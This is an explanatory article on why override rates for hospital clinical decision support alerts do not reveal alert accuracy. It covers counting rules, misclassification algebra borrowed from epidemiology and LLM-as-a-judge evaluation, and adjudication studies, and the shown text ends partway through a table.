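# What override rates do and do not reveal about the accuracy of deployed models

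## What counts as an override and how the rate is calculated

Clinical decision support is software that checks what a doctor, nurse or pharmacist is doing and shows a warning or recommendation while they are making a decision. The most widespread form checks for drug interactions, where one medicine alters the effect of another. When a user goes ahead despite a warning, the software logs an override. The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of warnings shown. It tends to be high for drug safety alerts, and *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 systematic review, cites a range of 49 to 96 percent.

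How much a rate near the top of that range reveals about the software's accuracy depends partly on how people respond to warnings and partly on what the hospital counts. Clinicians know their patients, but their rejecting nine warnings in ten doesn't by itself show that the software is wrong about nine times in ten. Most of the evidence concerns medication alerts. Most of these run on fixed rules, with the software checking each order against a list of hazardous drugs and combinations compiled by experts. Interpreting override rates poses the same problem for predictive models, which estimate a risk from past data.

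### From the order to the log

Until 2015, clinics at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston used a record system built by hospital staff, the Longitudinal Medical Record (LMR). *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened when a doctor there prescribed the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to a patient already taking warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The antibiotic hinders the body's clearance of warfarin, which can make warfarin's effect dangerously strong. As soon as the doctor selected the antibiotic, LMR checked it against known interactions, found the pair and opened a yellow box. The doctor could drop one of the drugs, but to keep both she had to give a reason, such as "Will monitor as recommended" or "No reasonable alternatives".

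The yellow box is an *alert*, a message that warns about, or recommends against, what the user is doing. Following its advice is *acceptance*, and proceeding against it is an *override*. Someone has to turn these definitions into a rule that a computer can apply to a log. Wright and colleagues counted an alert as accepted if the clinician cancelled the new order or discontinued the older drug, but did not count monitoring as acceptance. A doctor who chose "Will monitor as recommended" and then ordered the blood tests would therefore count as having overridden the alert.

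The logs record little about each response. *CDS Hooks*, a specification from the health care data standards body HL7, covers alerts passed between a record system and an outside decision-support service. It sets out a minimal log entry that identifies the alert, gives the time of the response and states whether the user accepted or overrode it. The user's reason is optional, and there is no field for whether the alert was right.

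The *override rate* is then a simple fraction:

override rate = overrides ÷ all alerts or recommendations shown

In its last six months, LMR showed 419 alerts about warfarin with the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. Clinicians accepted 133 and overrode 286, for an override rate of 68.3 percent.

### Alerts that need an answer and alerts that do not

LMR's yellow box was an *interruptive* alert, meaning the user could not continue without responding. For milder interactions, LMR showed a *passive* alert, a line of red text at the top of the ordering screen. Passive alerts require no response, and LMR's did not permit one. For the worst combinations, such as phenelzine with dextroamphetamine, which together may cause a hypertensive crisis, LMR used a *hard stop*, a red box that blocked the order until the prescriber removed one of the drugs. In some hospitals, a prescriber can get an order past a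 hard stop only if a third party approves it.

Papers define "hard stop" differently. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses the term for any alert that a prescriber must respond to before moving on, which would include LMR's yellow-box alerts. The definition affects the calculated rate because nobody can override a strict hard stop, so its acceptance rate is 100 percent by design. In LMR, clinicians accepted 29.3 percent of the yellow-box alerts. Including the hard stops raised the acceptance rate to 30.7 percent, although the increase did not reflect any additional agreement by clinicians.

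### Choices that change the number

The denominator of an override rate can include every alert, only the interruptive ones, or only those above some grade of severity. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* describes a hospital in Sydney that switched on every type of medication alert it had and soon afterwards showed doctors only the alerts classed as severe. Override rates from before and after that change cover different sets of alerts. Researchers also choose what to count. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020), a study at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul, left out minor alert types and doctors who had received fewer than 60 alerts over the study's 18 months.

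Dividing overrides by orders instead of alerts can also give a very different rate. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that physicians in Samsung's emergency department overrode 65,616 of 102,887 alerts, or 63.8 percent. Those physicians had entered 748,339 medication orders, so they overrode about nine alerts per 100 orders.

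Repeated alerts also complicate the count. If a patient has a recorded penicillin allergy and the doctor orders penicillin three days in a row, the log may show three overrides for what is really one judgment. In *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017) counted overrides at the Brigham with and without repeats. In the old system, 486 overridden allergy alerts represented 143 distinct combinations of patient and alert. Others remove repeats before they calculate anything. HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations* describes a trial of alerts about warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole in which 437 alerts fired and the investigators analyzed 342 as unique events.

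Some systems let users postpone an alert, and the override rate then depends on whether postponements count as overrides. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* describes alerts that fire again after clinicians postpone them. In *Pharmacogenomic panel testing for personalized supportive oncology*, users accepted 31 percent of alerts about drugs poorly suited to a patient's genes. They "dismissed" another 42 percent, meaning that they kept the order and the alert continued to fire. The hospital logged overrides as a separate response, so counting dismissals as overrides would add 42 percentage points to the override rate. The sample was only 26 alerts, but a larger one would require the same choice about how to count dismissals.

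A doctor may also cancel an order when the alert appears and enter it again a little later. If the log closes the case at the cancellation, it shows an acceptance. The warfarin trial counted a response as the desired one if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, so a reorder in the eleventh minute did not count against it. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, a later recount at Samsung, treated an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override.

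The most consequential case may be an alert that the doctor ignores. Samsung's passive medication alerts appear beneath the order line as the doctor types, and she doesn't have to respond. Cha and colleagues therefore inferred her response from the order. They recorded an override if the doctor left the dose unchanged after a dose alert, or kept both drugs after an interaction alert. By that rule, doctors overrode 61.9 percent of 2,706,395 alerts. Yoo and colleagues tested the same sort of inference against a manual review of sampled alerts by a doctor and a nurse, and it matched the reviewers' classification 95 percent of the time. That figure measures how well the algorithm spots an unchanged order, not whether the alert was correct. Under HL7's specification, the record system sends nothing to the decision-support service when a user ignores an alert, partly because the user may still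 come back to it. An ignored alert that counts as an override in the Seoul study would therefore be missing from a feedback log built to the HL7 standard.

### One hospital, two systems

On May 31, 2015, the Brigham replaced its in-house software with a commercial record system from the company Epic. The switch shows unusually directly how far the override rate can move while doctors treat much the same kinds of patients in the same institution. The hospital had trimmed its old rules over two decades. For the new system it bought a standard, much larger set of interaction rules and customized it very little. As the Brigham configured the system, every interaction alert became interruptive, the hard stops disappeared, and the alerts appeared together when the doctor signed her orders, so one click could override them all.

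Wright and colleagues compared interaction alerts in the outpatient clinics in the six months before the change with those in the six months after. Wong and colleagues compared allergy, interaction, geriatric and kidney-function alerts in three adult intensive care units in the last quarter of 2011 with those in the last quarter of 2015.

| Setting and measure | Old system | Commercial system | Source |
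|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics: interaction alerts per 100 orders | about 2 | about 11 | Wright and colleagues |
| Clinics: override rate, interaction alerts | 69.3% | 93.8% | Wright and colleagues |
| Intensive care: medication orders | 42,097 | 36,800 | Wong and colleagues |
| Intensive care: overridden alerts, all four types | 1,030 | 5,535 | Wong and colleagues |
| Intensive care: override rate, interaction alerts | 72.9% | 97.0% | Wong and colleagues |
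| Intensive care: override rate, allergy alerts | 90.7% | 93.4% | Wong and colleagues |

The clinical work changed far less than these figures did. Order volume in the clinics stayed about the same, though the comparison is approximate because the two systems log edits and refills differently. The intensive care units went from 60 beds to 58 between the two periods, and doctors there entered somewhat fewer orders but overrode more than five times as many alerts.

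Some of the rise comes from the counting rules. Warnings about the mildest interactions were passive in LMR and weren't counted, but the new system counts them because they interrupt the doctor. When both clinic counts include only the two more severe tiers, the new override rate drops slightly, from 93.8 to 92.4 percent. In intensive care, the new system moved most geriatric warnings to an earlier screen that does not log overrides. Recorded overrides of those warnings fell from 207 to 4, but doctors may have been ignoring them as often as before.

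Wright and colleagues accept that worse alerts played a part in the remainder. A larger, unpruned set of rules will produce more trivial warnings, and doctors will rightly dismiss them. But the override rate also rose for identical drug pairs, from 70.4 to 91.1 percent for citalopram with omeprazole and from 68.3 to 82.1 percent for ciprofloxacin with warfarin, although the drugs' pharmacology did not change when the new system arrived in May 2015. The matching is not perfect, since the citalopram alert also fired far more often in the new system (1,773 times against 716) and the researchers could not explain such shifts. Still, the override rate rose for every one of the most common shared pairs.

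The override rate does not show that clinicians in the clinics acted on about as many alerts per order under the new system as under the old one. The old system produced about 2 alerts per 100 orders, and clinicians accepted 30.7 percent of them, or roughly 0.6 per 100 orders. The new system produced about 11 alerts per 100 orders, and clinicians accepted 6.2 percent, or roughly 0.7 per 100 orders. The mix of accepted alerts got worse, though, because clinicians now overrode more than nine in ten of the most severe alerts, which LMR had not allowed them to override at all.

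### Why managers watch the rate

The override rate is available as soon as the doctor clicks. Calculating it takes only a database query, and it covers every user and every alert and gives managers a number to track from month to month. Hospitals also act on it. After acceptance fell at the Brigham, a committee of its parent organization suspected that the mildest alerts were distracting doctors from the rest and had them hidden starting in March 2016. This halved the number of interruptive interaction alerts, and the override rate for the most severe ones fell from 90.9 to 87.3 percent.

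Establishing whether an alert was correct is much harder than recording whether it was overridden. Somebody has to read the patient's record, decide whether the hazard applied, and perhaps wait for an injury that may never appear or may have another cause. If the doctor accepted the alert and withheld the drug, nobody can observe what the drug would have done. Cha and colleagues could calculate an override rate for 2.7 million alerts from stored data. Wong and colleagues needed a pharmacist to review the charts for 43 overrides of the most serious interaction alerts to find out whether they had harmed anyone. Yoo and colleagues could not judge whether any of the overrides they studied were appropriate, because the database held neither the doctors' reasons nor the outcomes.

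Two measures describe how accurate an alerting system is, and both need that slower kind of evidence. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts shown that were correct, meaning that the stated hazard applied to this patient at that time. *Sensitivity* is the share of real hazards for which the system raised an alert. Suppose a hospital shows 100 alerts in a week and the hazard was real in 20 of them, so the positive predictive value is 20 percent. If the week's orders contained 25 real hazards, the system caught 20 and missed five, so its sensitivity is 80 percent. Raising one measure tends to lower the other, since rules added to catch the missing five will usually produce more false alarms.

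A reviewer has to go back over the alerts to find the first figure. The second also requires searching the orders that raised no alert, which are not in the override log.

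## Why an override rate does not determine an error rate

In the earlier example, a hospital shows its doctors 100 alerts in a week, 20 of them correct. If the doctors override 10 of the correct alerts and 76 of the wrong ones, the log records 86 overrides. It would also record 86 if 60 of the alerts were correct and the doctors overrode 50 of those and 36 of the 40 wrong ones. The error rate, meaning the share of alerts that are wrong, is 80 percent in the first case and 40 percent in the second, and nobody could tell from the log which case had occurred.

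### One equation, three unknowns

Write *o* for the override rate and *p* for the share of alerts that are correct, which is the positive predictive value. Write *a* for the override rate among correct alerts and *b* for the override rate among wrong ones. Correct alerts make up a share *p* of the total and doctors override a fraction *a* of them, so they contribute *a·p* to the override rate. Wrong alerts make up the remaining 1 − *p* and contribute *b*·(1 − *p*). Adding the two gives:

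o = a·p + b·(1 − p)

The log gives only *o*, and one equation cannot determine three unknowns. To find *a*, *b* or *p*, somebody has to establish which alerts were correct. Here are three ways 1,000 alerts could produce 900 overrides.

| Share of alerts correct (p) | Override rate, correct alerts (a) | Override rate, wrong alerts (b) | Correct alerts overridden | Wrong alerts overridden | Override rate (o) |
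|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 92.1% | 25 of 50 | 875 of 950 | 90% |
| 50% | 85% | 95% | 425 of 500 | 475 of 500 | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 810 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 90% |

A manager who saw only the last column might order the same remedy in all three hospitals, such as removing some alert rules. That would help where 5 percent of alerts are correct, but where 90 percent are correct it would mostly remove correct warnings that doctors already ignore.

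Published measurements of *p* vary too widely to narrow its value much. *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry* (Carli, Fahrni and colleagues, 2018) summarized 17 studies of medication alerts and reported positive predictive values from 8 to 83 percent, with most between 20 and 40. Individual results in its table are as low as 1.4 and 2.3 percent. So 5 percent and 50 percent are both realistic, while 90 percent would be unusual for this kind of software. Carli and colleagues started by assuming that a low positive predictive value explains why clinicians override most alerts. That may often be true, but the equation allows a high override rate at any value of *p*, so the explanation needs separate evidence.

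Assuming that doctors override wrong alerts at least as often as correct ones, so that *b* is no smaller than *a*, does not narrow the range of possible error rates. If both rates are 90 percent, the override rate is 90 percent whatever the share of correct alerts. A hospital could narrow the range if it could show that its doctors override at most half of all correct alerts. At least half of the correct alerts would then be among those accepted, so if doctors accepted only 10 percent of all alerts, correct alerts could make up no more than 20 percent of the total. But to show this, the hospital would first have to identify a good sample of correct alerts, which it cannot do from the log.

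The override rate can still equal the error rate if the number of correct alerts that doctors override equals the number of wrong alerts they accept. The two mistakes then cancel in the total, but nothing in ordinary practice makes their numbers match.

### Correcting the rate

Epidemiologists use this equation to estimate how many people have a disease from the results of a test that misses some cases and raises some false alarms. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction that recovers the true share of people with the disease from the share who test positive. Researchers now apply it to "LLM-as-a-judge" evaluation, in which one language model marks another model's answers right or wrong. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls the underlying equation the classical misclassification relationship.

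In the case of alerts, the clinician takes the place of the imperfect test. Accepting an alert amounts to marking it correct, and overriding it amounts to marking it wrong. The comparison is loose, since a doctor may override an alert she believes, but the algebra does not depend on her reasons. Solving the equation for *p* gives:

p = (b − o) ÷ (b − a)

A hospital could therefore have experts check a sample of alerts, estimate *a* and *b* from it, and use them to convert later override rates into estimates of accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out what the equivalent procedure requires for language models. Their example judge recognizes 90 percent of correct answers and 70 percent of incorrect ones, so the raw share of answers it marks correct is too high when the true accuracy is below 75 percent and too low when it is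 above. In one of their examples, with 30 percent of answers marked correct, they needed about 200 human-labeled answers to narrow the uncertainty in the corrected figure to a range of less than 10 percentage points.

That judge separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well. The correction works far less well when the separation is poor, because the formula divides by *b* − *a*. If *a* is 85 percent and *b* is 95 percent, an override rate of 90 percent implies that half of the alerts are correct, and a rate of 91 percent implies that 40 percent are. A one-point change in the override rate, which a busy month could easily cause, moves the estimate by ten points. If *a* and *b* are equal, the formula divides by zero and the override rate provides no information about accuracy.

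Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. For overrides, J is *b* − *a*. The variance of the corrected estimate grows with 1/J², so halving the gap between *a* and *b* roughly quadruples the variance. In his tests on biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when it judged one language model's answers and only 0.09 when it judged another's. The margin of error for the lower figure included zero.

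Because those two figures differ, it is risky to save labor by measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model. Fiedler found that doing so could make the better model come out worse, with apparent confidence. A hospital would run the same risk if it measured *a* and *b* for allergy alerts and applied them to dose alerts, or if it applied last year's values to a new record system. When the Brigham changed its software, changes in *a* and *b* probably caused much of the rise in override rates for identical drug pairs.

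### Reviewing only the overrides

Many hospitals and researchers check alerts against patient records, but they tend to start with the overrides because an ignored warning seems the most likely source of harm. McCoy, Thomas and colleagues point out in *Clinical Decision Support Alert Appropriateness* that most studies have looked only at whether overrides were appropriate. Such a review can show how often the overridden alerts were wrong, but it leaves out errors among the alerts that clinicians accepted.

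Suppose doctors override 90 percent of alerts, and reviewers find that 20 percent of the overridden alerts were correct. Those correct alerts make up 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 percent, of all alerts shown. Nobody has checked the other 10 percent, which the doctors accepted. The share of all alerts that were correct, *p*, could therefore be anywhere from 18 percent, if every accepted alert was wrong, to 28 percent, if every one was correct. Reviewing more overrides cannot narrow that range.

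The width of the range equals the share of alerts that doctors accepted, so a review of overrides gives a narrow range for *p* when the override rate is very high. If the override rate were 50 percent and the reviewers found the same thing, *p* could lie anywhere from 10 to 60 percent. The review is less informative about how often doctors override correct alerts. In the example with 90 percent overrides, doctors overrode all of the correct alerts if *p* is 18 percent, but only 64 percent of them if *p* is 28 percent.

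Economists call this approach partial identification. They report the range of answers that the data allow, then add assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows the range. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) applied it to Illinois, where about 0.5 percent of the population had been tested by April 6, 2020. Without assumptions about the untested, the possible infection rates spanned more than 99 percentage points. Because testing went mainly to people with symptoms or known contacts, Manski and Molinari assumed that infection was no more common among the untested than among the tested. That assumption, together with some limits on the tests' accuracy, narrowed the range to between 0.1 and 51.7 percent.

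Similarly, if we assume that accepted alerts are correct at least as often as overridden ones, the lower limit in the example rises from 18 to 20 percent. The upper limit remains 28 percent until someone examines some of the accepted alerts.

The same arithmetic can show that a system is more accurate than its override rate suggests. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers 4,120 alerts about drugs risky for patients with poor kidney function. Prescribers overrode 3,221 of them (78.2 percent). Reviewers read the records for 289 overrides and judged only 85 (29.4 percent) appropriate. If an inappropriate override means that the alert was correct, and if the sampled overrides resemble the rest, then at least 55 percent of all the alerts were correct. Treating the override rate as an error rate would put that share at about 22 percent.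 The 55 percent figure is rough, because both conditions are approximations and the sample came from only 35 prescribers.

### Hazards that raise no alert

These calculations cover only alerts that the system showed. A hazard raises no alert if the software has no rule for it or the hospital has switched the rule off. Such misses affect neither the override rate nor the positive predictive value, so a hospital could know *p* exactly without knowing how many hazards its system misses.

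Hospitals can measure how often their systems miss dangerous orders by entering such orders on purpose. The Leapfrog Group, an American organization that rates hospitals, runs a test in which hospital staff enter 10 to 14 fictitious patients into their working record system. Licensed prescribers then enter a set of orders for these patients and note any warnings. The score is the share of unsafe orders for which the system gave the right alert. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 358 hospitals that used the same commercial set of rules, Medi-Span. Their average score was 61.1 percent in 2017 and 68.8 percent in 2019. Recent averages across all hospitals that take the test are about 75 percent.

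Much of the shortfall came from local settings. With every alert switched on, Medi-Span scored 94 percent on a version of the test. In 2018 the hospitals caught an average of 96.6 percent of the orders that were unsafe because of an allergy, but only 36.1 percent of those unsafe because of the patient's diagnosis and 22 percent of those unsafe because of the patient's age. Medi-Span with every alert on caught all of the diagnosis and age orders. The hospitals caught an average of 81.2 percent of the orders that could kill the patient. Two of the researchers work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells Medi-Span, and the test does not count the false alarms that would come with switching every alert on. The scores also cover planted orders, not the hazards a hospital meets in an ordinary week. Still, hospitals with the same rules can miss very different shares of dangerous orders. Individual scores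 in 2018 ranged from 24.2 to 100 percent.

Switching off alert rules can lower the override rate while causing the system to miss more hazards. In the hospital with 100 alerts and 86 overrides, 20 alerts were correct and the system missed five more hazards. Suppose the hospital removes a rule that produced 30 of the alerts, of which five were correct and doctors overrode 28. The override rate falls from 86 to 83 percent, and the positive predictive value rises from 20 to 21 percent. But sensitivity drops from 80 to 60 percent, because the system now catches 15 of the 25 real hazards instead of 20. The hospital may still decide that 25 fewer false alarms are worth five more missed hazards, but it can't weigh one against the other if it tracks only the override rate.

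### Four outcomes instead of two

To get at *a*, *b* and *p*, reviewers have to judge the alert and the response separately. McCoy, Waitman and colleagues (2012), in *A framework for evaluating the appropriateness of clinical decision support alerts*, set out a scheme for doing this, which they tried on medication alerts for patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. It sorts each alert into one of four outcomes:

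- A *success* is an appropriate alert to which the clinician responds appropriately.
- *Provider non-adherence* is an appropriate alert that the clinician wrongly overrides.
- A *justifiable override* is an inappropriate alert that the clinician rightly sets aside.
- An *unintended adverse consequence* is an inappropriate alert that leads the clinician to a wrong response, such as withholding a drug the patient needs.

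An override log does not distinguish non-adherence from justifiable overrides, or successes from cases in which a wrong alert misled somebody. For the kidney alerts, McCoy and colleagues found that both the alerts and the responses were mostly appropriate.

In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (2022), Park, Chae and colleagues applied the scheme to medication alerts in the emergency department at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. The alerts were passive and rule-based. Between August 2019 and June 2020, doctors there entered 374,133 medication orders and the system showed 39,286 alerts. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse wrote criteria for each kind of alert they reviewed, then checked 382 alerts against details in the patients' records, such as age, weight and laboratory results. Because the system had no prompt for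 doctors to explain their responses, Park and colleagues added a category for responses the reviewers could not judge.

| | Response appropriate | Response inappropriate | Response undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alert | 13 (successes) | 15 (non-adherence) | 0 |
| Wrong alert | 340 (justifiable overrides) | 8 (unintended adverse consequences) | 6 |

The reviewers found 28 correct alerts, or 7.3 percent of the 382. Doctors overrode 15 of those 28, so *a* is about 54 percent. They overrode 340 of the 354 wrong alerts, so *b* is about 96 percent. Putting these values into the equation gives the sample's override rate of 92.9 percent, or 355 of 382.

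That override rate is almost the same as the error rate in the sample, which was 92.7 percent. The two rates are close only because the number of correct alerts that doctors overrode (15) happened to be nearly equal to the number of wrong alerts that the researchers did not count as overridden (14, made up of the 8 with inappropriate responses and the 6 undecidable ones). The override rate also does not show that doctors overrode more than half of the correct alerts, 15 out of 28. That share is based on very few cases. Its standard margin of error runs from about 36 to 70 percent, and that range treats the alerts as a simple random sample, which they were not.

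### What the Samsung log recorded

Of the 382 alerts, the hospital's log listed 200 as overridden by doctors and 182 as not overridden. If doctors mostly follow good alerts and ignore bad ones, the second group should contain a much larger share of correct alerts. The reviewers found 14 correct alerts in each group, which is 7 percent of the logged overrides and 7.7 percent of the logged non-overrides. With numbers this small, the true gap could plausibly be five or six percentage points, but a doctor's logged response was close to useless for telling a correct alert from a wrong one. In the equation, *a* and *b*, as measured from the log, were nearly equal.

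The records suggest that this happened because doctors often removed an order when the alert appeared and then prescribed the same thing again. The log counted these cases as non-overrides, while the reviewers counted them as overrides if the new order came within 48 hours. The recount found 355 overrides, of which at most 200 can have come from the logged overrides, so at least 155 of the 182 logged non-overrides, or 85 percent, must have been overrides. The 48-hour limit may be somewhat generous, since a patient's condition can change in two days and justify an order that was wrong at first.

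After the recount, the doctors' decisions matched the quality of the alerts much better. Of the 355 alerts they overrode, 15 (about 4 percent) were correct, compared with 13 (nearly half) of the remaining 27. The doctors apparently did distinguish good alerts from bad ones to some extent, but this was not visible in the log.

Part of this improvement may come from how the researchers defined a correct alert. They required it to suit the patient's condition and to have helped the doctor with the order. An ignored alert can hardly have helped, so a reviewer who applied both requirements strictly would find no correct alerts among the overrides. The reviewers found 15, so they weren't always that strict, but they may have marked some ignored alerts as wrong partly because the doctor ignored them. If so, the true share of correct alerts was higher than 7.3 percent, and doctors overrode more than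 54 percent of them.

The choice of drugs also limits what the figures can represent. Of the 728 medications that triggered alerts, Park and colleagues picked 20 whose alerts doctors frequently overrode, because they expected those alerts to be the least relevant. They left out drug interactions and alerts that were hard to judge, such as those where the right dose varies widely with the illness. Of the 20 kinds of alert that remained, 15 were about doses. The 20 drugs produced about 44 percent of the department's alerts, but a sample chosen because doctors dismiss the alerts is likely to contain a higher proportion of bad ones than the system as a whole. The reviewers also took about ten logged overrides and ten logged non-overrides per drug, even though sodium bicarbonate had caused 2,125 alerts and another drug 271.

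Cha and colleagues had calculated an override rate of 61.9 percent for the whole hospital, and the rate in this sample was 92.9 percent. For the same reasons, the difference does not measure how much the log undercounts. The recount accounts for part of it, but selecting often-overridden drugs also raised the rate, and the hospital had meanwhile replaced Medi-Span with a Korean set of rules, KIMS POC.

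The reviewers also often disagreed with one another before they settled their differences by discussion. Kappa, a measure of agreement, is 1 when two reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. It was 0.47 for whether an alert was correct and 0.28 for whether the doctor's response was appropriate.

Kappa can be low even when reviewers agree on most cases, if nearly all the cases fall into one category. Suppose two reviewers each call 7.3 percent of the alerts correct. They would agree on about 86 percent of cases by chance, and a kappa of 0.47 would correspond to agreement on about 93 percent. They would still disagree on roughly 27 of the 382 alerts, almost as many as the 28 that the panel finally called correct. If a few discussions had ended differently, the share of correct alerts could have changed noticeably, and so could the estimate of how often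 doctors overrode them.

Reviewers at the same hospital had agreed much more closely on what doctors did. Their kappa was 0.82 in the earlier check by Yoo and colleagues, which asked only whether a physician had overridden an alert.

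## How reviewers decide whether an override was appropriate

Researchers try to make judgments about overrides more repeatable through *adjudication*, in which experts review a case afterwards using stated criteria. The experts call an override *appropriate* if they judge it clinically right. The studies here cover medication alerts triggered by fixed rules, and most come from Brigham and Women's Hospital and its partner, Massachusetts General.

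### From an alert to a verdict

Researchers can't read the charts behind thousands of overrides, so they choose which alerts to study and draw a sample. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied drug interaction alerts in 36 primary care practices that used the LMR electronic health record. They included only the middle tier of alerts, where serious injury was likely but the prescriber could still proceed. From 14,966 overrides, they kept those of prescribers who had received at least 20 alerts, picked the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and drew eight overrides from each. The resulting 496 cases all come from frequent overriders, who may judge alerts differently from their colleagues.

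A sample can also distort the mix of alerts. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, reviewed 307 of 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals and judged 79 percent of the sample appropriate. They sampled similar numbers of overrides from most alert types, although warnings about duplicate drugs made up 80 percent of all alerts. Weighting each type by its share of overrides would raise the figure to about 87 percent.

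The researchers then write the criteria for an appropriate override. For *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a group of six doctors, pharmacists and nurses adapted the step-by-step approach of an international kidney guideline. A reviewer first looked at six months of test results to see whether the patient's kidney function had declined. She then searched the record for evidence that supported the prescriber's stated reason, and checked whether the patient had already tried a substitute drug. The group tested these criteria on 50 overrides and revised them until its members agreed on more than 90 percent of the overrides.

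Slight and colleagues judged the overrides in two stages. A physician and a pharmacist first considered only the drugs and ruled some combinations inappropriate, such as sildenafil with nitroglycerin, which can make blood pressure fall sharply. They passed 338 of the 496 overrides. A pharmacist then read those 338 patients' charts to check whether the prescribers had done what they had promised. A prescriber who said they would monitor the patient had to order the relevant test within a set time, such as three days for methotrexate or two weeks for digoxin.

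Ideally, two people review every chart independently, compare verdicts and take any disagreement to a third. Sometimes the second reviewer reads only some of the charts. In Slight and colleagues' study, a physician independently checked 80 of the 338. Alsaidan and colleagues had two pharmacists assess every alert and discuss their differences, and they never needed the third pharmacist who was available to settle disagreements. Researchers normally calculate kappa from the verdicts reviewers reach before such discussions, because the discussions resolve the disagreements.

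### Three questions behind one verdict

A reviewer may judge whether the alert was correct, whether the override was clinically right, or whether the doctor gave an acceptable reason. Studies often treat these as one question, although the answers can differ.

For example, a doctor might keep a patient on warfarin while prescribing trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, override the interaction alert by selecting "Will monitor as recommended", and order a clotting test. The alert was correct, because the antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect. Reviewers would still judge the override appropriate if the patient needed the antibiotic and the test allowed the doctor to adjust the warfarin in time. A manager who assumed that every appropriate override meant a false alarm would count this alert as an error, even though it may have prompted the test.

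If the same doctor selects the same reason and never orders the test, the log is identical. This happened often in the primary care practices. Prescribers gave the reason "Will monitor as recommended" for 121 of the overrides that passed the first stage, but Slight and colleagues found that they had completed the monitoring in only 43 (35.5 percent). Across all stated reasons, prescribers carried out the intended action in 214 of the 338 cases.

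Slight and colleagues report that 68.2 percent of overrides were appropriate (338 of 496). If an appropriate override also had to be followed by the promised action, the rate would be 43 percent (214 of 496). The lower figure may be somewhat too low, because some patients could have had their tests outside the hospital network.

A poor reason can also accompany a sound decision. In the kidney study, physicians justified some overrides with "New evidence supports therapy of this type". The reviewers judged eight of these appropriate, but on other grounds, such as kidney function that had stayed near the drug's threshold. At the Saudi hospitals, 68 percent of the free-text explanations were meaningless strings such as "Gjgfh", which don't show whether the prescription was safe. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues found in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic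 health records* that some reasons passed responsibility to another person, who often could not see those reasons.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. It reports that researchers considered an override appropriate if the stated reason, such as "will monitor as recommended", was acceptable under their study's criteria and consistent with guidelines. Overrides of many correct alerts could meet that standard.

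Alsaidan and colleagues assessed separately whether the system had displayed each alert appropriately and whether the doctor had overridden it appropriately. Of 307 overridden alerts, they judged that the system had displayed 246 appropriately and that doctors had overridden 244 appropriately. Even if all 61 inappropriately displayed alerts were among the appropriate overrides, at least 183 alerts were both displayed and overridden appropriately. Treating every appropriate override as a false alert would give a false-alert rate of 79 percent, compared with 20 percent based on whether the alert was displayed appropriately.

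The true share of false alerts was probably higher than 20 percent, because the display test checked only whether an alert had fired according to its rule. A doctor who makes up a 9-milligram dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths can set off several duplicate-drug alerts that fit the rule, even though the patient is not getting the drug twice by mistake. Neither rate measures how often there was a real hazard.

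### The "Inaccurate warning" study

Hospitals might need less chart review if doctors reported which alerts were wrong. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018) tested this idea in the Brigham's intensive care units, using alerts from the commercial system that replaced LMR. Prescribers who overrode an alert could give no reason or choose one from a short menu that included "Inaccurate warning".

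Between June 15 and November 15, 2016, prescribers in these units overrode 26,501 alerts and chose "Inaccurate warning" as the reason for 268 of them, or 1.0 percent. This percentage does not show how many alerts were false, because only 22 of the 493 prescribers who overrode alerts ever chose that reason, and one resident chose it 24 times. Most prescribers who thought an alert was wrong presumably clicked past it or chose something else.

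The researchers reviewed the 93 overrides that concerned allergies, drug interactions or doses. A clinical pharmacist and a research assistant read the charts independently, and a physician settled any disagreement they could not resolve. The reviewers judged 61 of the overrides (66 percent) appropriate, but the percentage differed greatly among the three types of alert.

| Alert type | Reviewers called the override inappropriate if | Reviewed | Appropriate |
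|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | the patient had the recorded allergy, the reaction involved the immune system, the patient had not tolerated the drug since, and no desensitization was under way | 48 | 40 (83%) |
| Dose | the dose ignored real kidney impairment, lacked support in the literature, or omitted or misapplied a required weight calculation | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Drug interaction | the combination put the patient at risk of the harm in question, however rare | 15 | 0 |

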